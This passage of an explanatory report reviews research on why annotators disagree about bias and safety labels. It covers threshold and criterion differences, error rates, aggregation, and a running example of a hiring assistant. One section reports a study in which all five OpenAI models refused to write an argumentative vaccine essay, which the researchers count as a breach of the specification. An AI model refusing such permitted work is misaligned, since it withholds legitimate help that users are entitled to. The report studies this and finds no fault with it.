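| Substance abuse | 68 | 24 |
| Personality | 46 | 44 |
| Attitudes to crime | 40 | 51 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26 | 67 |
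| Education and behaviour at school | 21 | 71 |

The participants also rated eight properties of each feature, including whether it was relevant to the decision, whether anyone could assess it reliably, whether it was private, whether people could choose to change it, whether it could cause a defendant to breach bail, and whether it could result from belonging to a legally protected group.

Two people who disagree about using school grades might have different beliefs about grades, or they might hold the same beliefs and weigh them differently. To tell which, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues fitted a single formula that uses a person's ratings of a feature's properties to predict whether that person will call the feature fair. The formula gives each property the same weight for everyone, so it would predict badly if people weighed the properties very differently. It correctly predicted 88% of judgements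 in the crowdwork sample and 87% in a more representative sample of 380 people. Always guessing "fair" would have been right about 57% of the time in the crowdwork sample, with neutral ratings counted as fair.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from what people believe about the features. They disagreed most about causes, such as whether a feature leads to breaches of bail or results from membership of a protected group. They agreed more about relevance, reliability and privacy, at least for some features.

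Reply E raises similar questions, such as whether people with career gaps perform worse in the job and whether most gaps come from looking after children. The data scientist could check how earlier recruits with gaps performed, and the team could show the result to every annotator before asking for new labels. If all five annotators then agree, they had been disagreeing about a fact.

Factual beliefs may explain less of the disagreement than they appear to. Relevance had by far the strongest link to fairness, with each extra point on the relevance scale multiplying the odds of a "fair" rating by 2.47. But asking whether information is relevant to a bail decision is close to asking whether a judge should use it, so some apparently factual answers may reflect differences in values. People may also adjust their factual beliefs to suit their verdict. A separate group rated the properties without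 being asked about fairness, and their ratings were much the same. The fairness question is therefore unlikely to have distorted the answers, but people could have fitted their beliefs to their moral views long before the survey. The formula was also wrong about a third of the time when people called a feature "slightly unfair" or gave a neutral rating, and such close calls are common in disputed cases.

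People can also agree on broad principles and still judge particular systems differently. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, asked 110 non-experts to assess AI systems for public services, such as allocating housing or detecting immigration fraud. Ninety per cent agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, and 74% rejected the idea that it should rely on objective data alone. But when they rated how risky a mistake by each system would be, about 37% of the variation came from some people giving consistently higher ratings than others.

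None of the personal values that Jackson and colleagues analyzed, such as benevolence and security, significantly predicted the ratings, and neither did any demographic characteristic. Some people may simply choose higher numbers on any scale, and the study may have been too small to detect modest effects. The agreement on principles may be partly artificial, since every participant first saw a worked example by a fictional social worker who cared about housing and jobs. For the hiring team, this means that a user who is consistently stricter than the developer does not necessarily have different values.

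### Working out an annotator's rule from the labels

Asking annotators to explain their labels takes time, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Partly for these reasons, Oesterling and colleagues developed a four-step method called Annotator Policy Models, which tries to infer each annotator's rule from the labels alone.

Software first marks the concepts present in each text. To draw up the list, a language model picks out words and phrases that matter for safety from a collection of texts. For one dataset, the researchers had 483 concepts after merging near-duplicates. A concept such as "mention of a weapon" describes the content without labelling it harmful or harmless, so the annotators make that judgement.

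The researchers then fit a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version adds up weights for the concepts that are present:

score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ, with every w ≥ 0

Here c is 1 if the text contains the concept and 0 otherwise, w is the weight this annotator seems to give the concept, and b is a starting value, normally negative. The model predicts "unsafe" when the score is above zero. Another version learns rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are both present, or if C is present". Both versions treat a text as safe unless it contains something that counts against it. If the rule-based version were fitted to the hiring team's bias labels, the user's rule might be "biased if the reply mentions gender, or if the ranking uses family circumstances", while the developer's might be only "biased if the reply states a stereotype".

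The third step is to compare the rules and pick out those that only one annotator seems to use. As a test, Oesterling and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o label texts first as if weapons were safe, then as if drugs were safe. As expected, the rules found only in the weapons-are-safe labels were all about drugs, and the rules found only in the drugs-are-safe labels were all about weapons.

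A rule could still reflect a coincidence in the data. If every reply that mentions childcare also mentions women, we can't tell from the labels which of the two an annotator objects to. In the last step, a language model edits texts that the annotator labelled unsafe, removing or altering the concepts behind the prediction and changing as little else as possible. If the annotator's label then changes, those concepts probably mattered. In trials with five language models as annotators, the predicted label matched the annotator's label for most of the edited texts. Some edits were useless because they only added a disclaimer and left the content unchanged.

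On one dataset, the rule version predicted unseen labels with 91% accuracy for the human labels that came with the dataset and 71% to 83% accuracy for the labels from five language models. Accuracy can overstate how well the rules work when most texts are safe. For one of the language models, the rules predicted 73% of the labels correctly but caught only 47% of the texts that the model had labelled unsafe.

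### Three disagreements about chatbot replies

Oesterling and colleagues applied the method to the DICES data, using all 123 annotators' labels for the 350 conversations. The user had often said something harmful before the reply the annotators judged. For these conversations, the list of concepts also described how each side behaved, for example "model: asks a follow-up question". The researchers compared each annotator's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels and found three patterns.

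- Some annotators judged the user's words instead of the reply. They labelled a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely.
- Some labelled a reply unsafe when the chatbot deflected, changing the subject without refusing or correcting the user. The experts considered this safe.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which could encourage the user to continue. The experts considered this safe too.

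The researchers call the first pattern a failure to carry out the task. They attribute the other two to policy ambiguity, because the policy did not clearly cover deflection or follow-up questions. That is plausible, but a difference in values could produce the same labels. An annotator might know that the policy allows deflection and still think that a chatbot should challenge a racist remark. The researchers acknowledge that they can use their models to identify which annotators disagree and about what, but not why.

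The same uncertainty affects their comparison of demographic groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot later replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial annotators found the reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues treat such differences as signs of different values, without claiming that age causes them. But if the policy is unclear about how to respond to false claims, the two groups may just have interpreted it differently.

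The analysis has other limits. A language model marks the concepts, so any concept it misses can't appear in an annotator's rule. The comparison uses expert labels as the reference, so it counts any difference as the annotator's departure, even when the experts are wrong. The 123 annotators include the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work, and some of the apparent misunderstandings may come from those 19. The accuracy figures come from other datasets, so they don't show how well the rules fit these annotators.

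The models also represent exceptions poorly, because a concept can only make a text more likely to be labelled biased. Bias policies often contain exceptions, such as Hida and colleagues' rule that factual statements are unbiased unless they treat a group unfairly. To represent such a rule, a team would have to add the opposite as a separate concept, for instance "makes an unsupported claim about a group". A team with six replies has far too few labels to fit a model to any annotator, although it could still edit a reply and see which annotators change their labels.

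### When annotators are unsure

A yes-or-no label doesn't show how certain the annotator was. Two people who both find reply D a close call may label it differently, and their labels will look the same as those of two people with firm, conflicting opinions. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, separate these situations by asking each annotator to mark a range of acceptable ratings on a scale. Wide ranges indicate ambiguity, meaning that the annotators are unsure, while ranges in different places indicate disagreement.

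Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges. The disagreement score starts from the share of one annotator's range that another's covers. Wide ranges overlap easily, so Chen and Zhang subtract the overlap they would expect by chance, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is the width of the other annotator's range:

agreement of i with j = (share of i's range that j's range covers) − (width of j's range)

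They add up these values for each annotator, average the totals and reverse the sign, so that a higher score means more disagreement.

Suppose two annotators rate the bias in replies C and D by each marking a range on a scale from 0 to 1. For reply C, one marks 0.1 to 0.3 and the other 0.7 to 0.9. Ambiguity is only 0.2, but the ranges do not overlap, so the disagreement score is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. For reply D, both mark 0.2 to 0.8. Ambiguity is 0.6 and the ranges overlap completely, so the disagreement score is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The annotators need to discuss reply C with each other and get more information to rate reply D.

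Chen and Zhang's procedure follows this logic. An item with high ambiguity gets more context. For an item with high disagreement, a new group rates it, discusses the differences and writes a guideline for future annotators. Chen and Zhang tried both remedies on 50 pairs of words, rated for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, rated for toxicity. The extra context was an example sentence for each word or, for a Wikipedia comment, the comment it replied to. Five people rated each item under each condition, with different people each time. The table shows the change in the most uncertain tenth of items.

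| Measure and remedy | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity, after adding context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement, after adding guidelines from discussion | −22.2% | −11.2% |

A tenth of 50 items is only five, and unusually high scores tend to fall when they are measured again, even if nothing else has changed. But the results for the other remedy give a rough check on that tendency. Context did not significantly reduce disagreement in the most disputed items, and guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity in the most ambiguous ones, so the choice of remedy seems to have made a difference.

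The remedies also had side effects. When every item came with context, average disagreement rose by 2.1% for word similarity and 3.5% for toxicity, although neither rise was statistically significant. The extra information may have given some annotators new things to disagree about. The guidelines made the most disputed word pairs significantly more ambiguous, perhaps because they drew attention to meanings that people had not considered. Chen and Zhang also simulated applying remedies only to the most uncertain items, matching each remedy to the item's problem. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly.

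Some of the guidelines only replaced one ambiguous term with another. For example, "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic" leaves annotators to argue about what is condescending. This may be one reason discussion helped less with toxicity than with word similarity. In their simulation, Chen and Zhang dealt with ambiguity first because earlier research had found that discussion can fail when people lack context.

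### Annotators' own accounts

Annotators can also review their disagreements and say what caused them. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three people labeled each Reddit comment for what it implied, about whom, and whether the implication was negative. The annotators of the English comments later reviewed their disagreements on 47 comments. They corrected their own errors and classified the remaining disagreements, partly by majority vote and partly by discussion.

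The table shows the results for three of the questions as percentages of the 47 comments. Some columns do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Result | Whom the comment is about | Positive, neutral or negative | Situation, quality or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed from the start | 68 | 55 | 38 |
| Error by at least one annotator | 6 | 21 | 11 |
| Different answers, all correct | 11 | 0 | 23 |
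| Different but defensible readings | 13 | 4 | 15 |
| None of these explanations | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| A mixture | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The causes varied with the question. When annotators disagreed about whether an implication was positive or negative, the most common cause was error. When they had to choose between a situation, a quality and a behaviour, they most often disagreed because all the answers were correct. A long comment can imply several things, and annotators could pick different ones. In a comment about a protest in Belgium, one annotator found criticism of the police, and another found criticism of the police in comparison with the protesters. Members of the hiring team could similarly give different reasons for labelling reply D as biased and all be right.

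These figures are weak evidence of how often people disagree over whether something is biased at all. Schouten and colleagues selected only comments on which the annotators had already agreed about toxicity, which left out the most basic kind of dispute. The annotators could also see one another's answers and were judging their own work. They may have found it easier to call a colleague's answer defensible than to call it wrong.

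*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter test for errors. Four annotators read 500 pairs of statements, decided whether the first statement made the second true, false or neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason.

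By this test, 37.6% of the pairs had at least one erroneous label. In one pair, the first statement was that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that preprints can cost as much as $5. An annotator had labelled the second statement true, apparently after misreading cents as dollars, and later rejected their own reason for the label. Removing labels whose annotators had rejected their own reasons raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Some of these rejections may have been changes of mind rather than corrections of errors, since the annotators had by then read other people's reasons. The researchers had also drawn the pairs from a collection of items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so errors may be rarer in ordinary data.

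After this check, the annotators still disagreed about many pairs. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyses the same judgements and finds that some annotators were consistently stricter about other people's labels, and that certain annotators regularly agreed or clashed with each other. Carelessness is unlikely to produce such regular patterns. The patterns suggest that the annotators had lasting differences in how they read the statements, though with only four people it is hard to say how common such differences are.

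### Four quick checks

These studies suggest a sequence of steps for narrowing down the cause of a dispute. A small team could use it on each disputed case without special software. None of the studies tested the whole sequence, so it is a practical starting point rather than an established procedure.

The team can begin by having the annotators label the reply again without seeing their earlier labels, preferably after some weeks and mixed in with other replies. People often change their answers. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged the wording of research papers, partly by whether it was annoying. When 80 items came up a second time without warning, one person kept 61 labels and the other kept 67, so about one label in five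 changed. If the hiring team's labels were equally unstable, all five labels for a reply would stay the same only about one time in three. The team may therefore not need to meet about a three-to-two vote that becomes four to one the second time.

If an annotator labels the same item differently the second time, one of the labels may be a slip, or the annotator may find the case difficult. An annotator who gives the same label twice may still be wrong. For example, the DICES annotators who judged the user's words had misunderstood the task and would probably have made the same mistake again.

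Asking each annotator which words decided the label can expose that kind of mistake. Annotators can highlight the words, as they did for HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts. If somebody highlights the applicant's question instead of the assistant's reply, the team has found a task error. If two people highlight different parts of the reply, they may be answering different questions. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), annotators who gave the same kind of reason for a judgement about two statements usually also gave the same label. When people highlight the same words and still disagree, the team should look for the cause in their beliefs, their reading of the rule or their values.

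People can be wrong about their own reasons, so the next check is to change one detail and ask for a new label. The team could change the applicant in reply D from a woman to a man. An annotator who objected to the assumption that women need flexible hours should now find the reply unbiased, while one who dislikes any unrequested advice about working hours should still call it biased. For reply E, the team could change a fact instead, by asking the annotators to suppose that people with career gaps perform as well as everyone else. If the developer now calls the ranking biased, the original disagreement was at least partly about whether gaps affect performance, and evidence might settle it.

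Finally, the team can ask how the assistant ought to handle the case, whatever the current rule says. If the developer and the user both say it should ignore gaps of less than two years, they agree on the right result. The problem is then the phrase "unrelated to the job", and they can replace it with the two-year rule. But the developer may say that the assistant should count every gap that predicts performance, while the user says it should never count time spent caring for a child. If they disagree in this way after seeing the same evidence, a clearer rule can only tell annotators which view to apply.

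## How reliably do disputed cases show where the boundary of bias lies?

Asking annotators to relabel a reply, or rewriting it to see who changes their label, takes time, so a team that does this for every disputed case will want to know how often it finds a boundary case. A boundary case is an output whose correct label is unclear or contested under the current bias policy. Such cases are probably more common among disputed outputs than among agreed ones. But careless labels also cause disputes, and annotators can agree on a boundary case by chance or because they all overlook the same thing.

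### Why splits might gather at a threshold

Most categories have clear members and doubtful ones. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students to make 540 judgements about whether an item belonged to a category, then repeated the questions in a second session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. For in-between items such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their answers in the second session.

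People may disagree because they judge items on the same scale but draw the line at different points. If so, the hiring team could arrange its replies from harmless to blatantly biased, and each annotator would label everything past their own threshold as biased. Annotators would then disagree only about replies that fall between the strictest threshold and the most lenient.

If annotators differ only in their thresholds, a stricter annotator will object to every reply that a more lenient one objects to, and a team can check whether this holds. The developer objected only to A, the requirements engineer to A, C, D and E, and the user to those four and F, so each list fits inside the next. But the data scientist objected to A and E, and the client to A and D. No single ordering of the replies could produce both lists, so either one of the two annotators made a mistake or they were applying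 different criteria.

Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, studied 250 students' judgements about eight categories, including sports. They found that differences in where students set the threshold did not fully explain the answers, because groups of students also used different criteria. For example, people who think a sport must be physically demanding will accept hiking before darts, while people who care more about rules and competition will accept darts first. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, had 60 students make 132 such judgements twice, and attributed several of the changed answers to students switching criteria.

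When annotators split on a label, they may therefore disagree about how much bias is acceptable or about what to measure. Either disagreement can make an output a boundary case, but if annotators use different criteria, there may be no single boundary for the team to find.

### Hateful or merely offensive

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked for a threshold in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that led to their choice. People wrote these posts, so the results may not apply to AI outputs.

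The annotators disagreed about 48.7% of the 15,383 posts in the training set. In the separate test set they disagreed about 950 posts. For 405 of these (42.6%), every annotator chose either "hateful" or "offensive", so they all objected to the post but disagreed about how bad it was. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that people draw the line between offence and hatred in different places.

The 42.6% alone does not show that disputes concentrate between "hateful" and "offensive". That would require comparing it with the share expected from how often annotators used each label, which Muhumuza and colleagues do not do. In the other 545 disputed posts, at least one annotator chose "normal", so most disputes were partly about whether anything was wrong. Their chi-square test, which checks whether rates differ by more than chance would explain, compares how often annotators disagreed about posts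 with each final label: 67.9% for offensive, 50.5% for hateful and 35.5% for normal. These rates clearly differ (p < 0.0001), but the test does not address the 42.6%. "Offensive" might well have the highest rate anyway, because it is the middle label and annotators can depart from it in both directions.

The highlighted words are more informative. For the 405 posts, Muhumuza and colleagues measured overlap as the number of words both annotators highlighted divided by the number that at least one of them highlighted. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58.2% had an overlap above one half, and some highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was about the same for pairs who chose different labels (0.586) as for pairs who chose the same label (0.568).

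Misreading is therefore unlikely to explain most of these disputes, though different interpretations of "hateful" or wrong clicks still could. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that, with three annotators per post, a two-to-one vote could reflect different thresholds or one annotator's mistake.

They also trained three classifiers, programs that predict a post's label, based on a small language model called BERT. One learned from the majority label and another from the share of annotators who chose each label. The third learned to predict the labels of 106 individual annotators and averaged its predictions. The table shows percentages, with accuracy measured against the majority label.

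| Measure | Trained on majority labels | Trained on vote shares | Trained on individual annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9 | 57.7 | 54.5 |
| Drop, in percentage points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Accuracy on hateful–offensive disputes | 59.5 | 60.5 | 55.3 |
| Average confidence when wrong on those disputes | 71.0 | 64.8 | 49.5 |

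The drop suggests that slips do not explain all the disputes. If one annotator had slipped on an obvious post, the other two would still be right, and a classifier should predict their label about as easily as it does for agreed posts. Many of the disputed posts must therefore be harder to classify.

But a post can be hard to label without being a boundary case. Sarcasm can fool both a classifier and a hurried annotator even when a careful reader would have no doubt. The scoring also exaggerates the problem, because it counts a prediction that matches the one dissenting annotator as an error. All three classifiers did slightly better on the hateful–offensive disputes than on disputed posts overall, so their accuracy doesn't suggest that this boundary was unusually difficult.

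### Careful annotators who still disagree

Carelessness is easier to rule out when a study tests its annotators. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments as sexist or not. The annotators disagreed about 34.1% of the comments. The researchers had also hidden 450 test comments whose correct label followed clearly from the guidelines. The nine annotators labelled these correctly 98.3% of the time on average, and the least accurate did so 95.3% of the time.

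If three annotators made independent mistakes at the average rate, they would split on about 5% of clear comments, or about 13% at the least accurate annotator's rate. Ordinary comments are probably harder to label than ones chosen for their clarity, but carelessness is still unlikely to explain most of the disputes.

Differences in strictness do not explain the disagreements either. If three annotators differed only in strictness, they would disagree about exactly the comments that the strictest labels sexist and the most lenient does not. The share of disputed comments would then equal the difference between the shares that these two annotators label sexist.

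| Dialect | Lowest and highest share labelled sexist | Gap, in points | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi | 36.7% and 49.2% | 12.5 | 37.8% |
| Egyptian | 32.4% and 36.2% | 3.8 | 29.5% |
| Moroccan | 33.2% and 55.3% | 22.1 | 34.8% |

In all three groups, annotators disagreed about more comments than this would predict. The Egyptian annotators were almost equally strict, meaning they labeled about the same number of comments sexist, but they still split on nearly three comments in ten. This fits the idea that people use different criteria. When the annotators saw 96 comments a second time, they gave the same label 93.4% of the time on average, so they weren't simply guessing.

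The videos were about gender-related topics, and Bazaid and Zubiaga included extra comments that a language model had flagged as sexist. The 34.1% therefore does not estimate how often people would disagree about ordinary YouTube comments.

As with HateXplain, models did worse on the disputed comments. The classifiers trained on majority labels and the language model GPT-5.6 Terra were wrong on 30% to 45% of them, compared with 9% to 23% of the comments annotators agreed on. But no model could reliably identify the disputed comments. The best ranked a disputed comment above an agreed one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 60% for a simple method based on word counts. A team that wants to know which outputs people will dispute still has to ask several people.

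### When annotators disagree about almost everything

Disputes can mark a boundary only if annotators agree elsewhere. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about posts containing slurs that some members of their communities have reclaimed. The study used 100 posts for each of three slurs, and 21 people completed the task. Krippendorff's alpha never exceeded 0.33 on any question. On whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.25, even though the researchers told annotators to assume first that a post's author belonged to the group and then that the author did not.

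Where agreement is this close to chance, a split is little reason to think that one post lies nearer a boundary than another.

Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One post mentioned wanting "a lemonade moment", which one reader took as a reference to Beyoncé and another found meaningless. In interviews, people also described personal differences that more context would not resolve. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the slur for gay men because it seemed to belong to a different community.

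These answers show that people who share an identity can still disagree, but they aren't good evidence of how these communities divide in general, because the annotators were few, had no training and came from networks for AI researchers. If the hiring team asked several women to judge reply D, it might learn why some of them find the advice on flexible hours offensive, but it should not expect them all to agree.

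### Using disagreement to find gaps in written rules

Disagreement between AI models can also help a team test its policy. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined OpenAI's model specification, which sets out how the company's models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two values, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. Twelve models from four companies answered each request, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the scores for each value and taking the larger of the two.

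Next, three models judged whether the answers from five OpenAI models complied with the specification. An answer failed if most of the judges found it non-compliant or unclear.

| Requests | At least one of the five answers failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

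Zhang and colleagues care most about the last column, because if five models give very different answers and all of them fail, there may be no answer that satisfies the rules. All five OpenAI models failed on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed little and 9.7% of those where they disagreed a lot. In some of these cases, the instruction to assume that users mean well conflicted with restrictions on dangerous information. In another, two answers about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions took opposite sides, and both broke the rule to keep "an objective point of view".

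Disagreement was therefore a useful way to narrow the search. But even when models disagreed strongly, at least one answer passed for more than 90% of requests, so the rules could usually be followed. Some requests revealed less clear-cut problems. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the models refused and all passed, although some offered safety advice and others offered nothing. The specification gave no basis for preferring one refusal to another.

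The judges' own disputes are closer to disputes over bias labels. Each pair of judges agreed on about 68% to 77% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. One judge accepted a simplified explanation of how banks assess loans because it was educational, while another rejected it as financial advice without a disclaimer. Zhang and colleagues found that most such disputes came from different interpretations of the specification, not from oversight. The failure rates in the table therefore depend on judges who often read the rules differently.

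A stronger test is to clarify the rules and see whether the disputes disappear. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had six models label chatbot conversations for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 conversations per 1,000, depending on the models and the category. With long definitions that settled many doubtful cases, pairs of the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000. Many of the original disputes therefore came from gaps in the definitions, although the greater agreement does not show that the new rulings were right.

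### How often a split means a boundary case

A simple calculation shows how reliably a split between annotators indicates a boundary case. Suppose that 20% of outputs are boundary cases, on which each annotator is equally likely to choose either label. The other 80% are clear, and annotators mislabel them 10% of the time. All labels are independent.

Three annotators will split on a boundary case unless all three tosses come out the same way, so the probability is 1 − 2 × 0.5³ = 0.75. On a clear case, they will split unless all three are right or all three are wrong, so the probability is 1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 0.27. The probability that a disputed case is a boundary case is therefore

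(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.27) = 0.15 / 0.366 = 0.41

More than half of the disputes come from mistakes on clear cases. The annotators get nine out of ten of these cases right, but there are four times as many clear cases as borderline ones. The table gives the expected results for 10,000 outputs.

| Vote | Boundary cases | Clear cases | Share that are boundary cases |
|---|---|---|---|
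| Three annotators, 3–0 | 500 | 5,840 | 8% |
| Three annotators, 2–1 | 1,500 | 2,160 | 41% |
| Five annotators, 5–0 | 125 | 4,724 | 3% |
| Five annotators, 4–1 | 625 | 2,628 | 19% |
| Five annotators, 3–2 | 1,250 | 648 | 66% |

With five annotators, a three-to-two vote is much better evidence of a boundary case than any vote among three. But counting every split among five is less reliable than counting every split among three, since only 36% of the splits among five are boundary cases. A four-to-one vote barely changes the original estimate of 20%. On these assumptions, the hiring team should look first at C, D and E, while F is about as likely to be a boundary case as a reply picked at random.

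The results depend heavily on how careful the annotators are.

| Error rate on clear cases | Boundary cases among 2–1 votes | Boundary cases among 3–2 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 76% | 98% |
| 5% | 57% | 87% |
| 10% | 41% | 66% |
| 20% | 28% | 38% |

The figures also depend on how common boundary cases are. If only 5% of outputs were boundary cases and annotators still erred 10% of the time, the figures would fall to 13% for a two-to-one vote and 29% for a three-to-two vote. A team can estimate its annotators' error rate with control items, as Bazaid and Zubiaga did, but it can't know the share of boundary cases in advance.

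The coin toss is the least realistic assumption. If coin tosses explained most of the disputes over Arabic comments, annotators would have changed about one in five of their labels when they saw comments again, provided the repeated comments were typical. They changed about one in 15. Real annotators often have settled but different views, so which outputs they dispute depends on who is on the panel. Adding new annotators would then reveal more than collecting new labels from the same people.

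The calculation also treats every dissenting label alike. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 19 comments that made derogatory generalisations about women but most annotators had labelled not sexist. For 14 of them, one annotator had chosen "sexist", and it would be rash to dismiss those labels as mistakes. In the hiring example, the user's objection to reply F is also worth reading, whatever the vote count.

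Annotators' backgrounds can help separate careless labels from sincere disagreement. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that removes careless labels but keeps disagreements that follow group lines. On artificial data, the model recovered the correct labels better than traditional methods for combining them. But when a panel has only one member of a group, such a model has little data on that group and may treat that person's considered objection as a mistake.

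Errors and disputes can also follow different patterns. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* reports that when annotators labelled pairs of statements, departures from the consensus depended more on the pair than on the annotator, whereas labels that annotators later rejected as their own mistakes depended almost entirely on the annotator. The study had only four annotators, but the result suggests a useful check. If the hiring team keeps disagreeing about career gaps, whoever is labelling, the problem is more likely to be the policy than the annotators. If the disputes keep arising because of one person, the team should find out whether that person is careless or has a consistent view that the others do not share.

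### Boundary cases that nobody disputes

Agreement can also mislead a team. Under the coin-toss assumption, three annotators agree by chance on a quarter of boundary cases, which is 500 of the 2,000 in the example. Five annotators agree by chance on about 6%, so a larger panel makes chance agreement less common.

Adding annotators does not help when they all tend to make the same mistakes, for example because of the common misunderstandings that Harvey and colleagues describe. If mistakes were independent, three people who each get 10% of clear cases wrong would all get the same one wrong only once in 1,000 cases, but a shared misunderstanding can lead all three to make the same mistake every time.

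Berlin and Swanda reviewed 91 conversations on which most human annotators disagreed with most models, and found that annotators had made the same kinds of mistakes. Many had flagged alarming words without applying the written rules, for example by labelling a death threat as harassment when it had no identifiable target. Others had chosen a related category and overlooked the one they were supposed to judge. The researchers identified these mistakes using rules they had written themselves, but the example shows how a majority can misapply a policy in the same way.

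Models also share mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. Berlin and Swanda therefore compare models from different companies and treat agreement among models from one family as weak evidence that a rule is clear.

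A blind spot is harder to recognise when people disagree about the right answer. In the Arabic study, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged as sexist 35 comments that gave women religious or modesty advice and that most annotators had labelled not sexist. All three annotators had agreed on 23 of these. One comment told a woman that wearing the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. The annotators may have had a blind spot about pressure on women, or the model may have misclassified religious advice as sexism. Bazaid and Zubiaga conclude that they can't tell which from their data. A team that reviewed only the comments its annotators disagreed about would have missed the 23 unanimous ones.

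Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers consider this a breach of the specification, which calls for models to present views from across the range of opinion. Someone else might defend the refusals by citing the specification's principle of factual accuracy. Looking for disagreement between the models would not have revealed this conflict between the two principles.

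Agreement can also result from how a team selects its annotators. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, warns that teams can raise their agreement scores by removing people whose labels differ from the rest. If the hiring team replaced its user with a second developer, it might have fewer disputed cases but no better idea of what counts as bias.

Agreement is still some evidence that a label is correct. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product information for online shops, had a person check 400 labels that 21 model judges had reviewed. The checker found nothing to correct in the 100 unanimous cases and overturned 12 of the 300 on which the judges had split. Finding no errors in 100 cases is still compatible with a true error rate of about 3%, and product information is easier to verify than bias. But checking agreed cases as well as disputed ones, as this study did,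 is the only way to find out how far agreement can be trusted.

### Sampling disputed and agreed outputs

The hiring team could give each output in a random sample to three annotators, then send only the disputed ones to two more. In the example with 10,000 outputs, this takes 37,320 labels instead of the 50,000 needed to give every output five. The team would find 1,125 boundary cases with three-to-two votes instead of 1,250, but boundary cases would still make up about 66% of the three-to-two votes. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) similarly recommends assigning more annotators to items likely to divide opinion and fewer to items with a strong consensus.

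For a few important cases, the team might want to know whether users fall into opposing camps. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) suggests that 20 annotators per item give a reasonably reliable estimate of this polarisation, and that adding more annotators improves the estimate only slightly.

The team also needs a random sample of the outputs on which everyone agreed. People who differ from the original annotators in background and role should review this sample without seeing the earlier labels, to uncover blind spots the annotators shared. If a blind spot affects 2% of the agreed outputs, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. For a blind spot that affects 1%, the team would need about 300. The new reviewers must also recognise the problem, so it makes sense to include people from the groups that the outputs describe.

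A language model from another company could label all the outputs the annotators agreed on, and the team could read those where its label differs from theirs. This would have found the comments about modesty. The model's label should only be a reason to look again, because it may be wrong. The model may also miss the same problems the annotators missed, so the team still needs the random sample.

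Finally, the team can write test cases in which two of its rules conflict, as Zhang and colleagues did on a much larger scale. In one such case, an applicant might ask whether women usually stay long at the company, and the true answer is discouraging. These cases can expose a gap in the policy before a real applicant encounters it. The team should keep them separate from the random samples, because they don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

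## How can conflicting labels be combined into one verdict?

Once a team has found its disputed cases, it still needs a single verdict on each output to decide whether to fix, block or release it. An aggregation rule combines several labels into one verdict, and different rules can give different verdicts on the same labels.

### Four ways of counting votes

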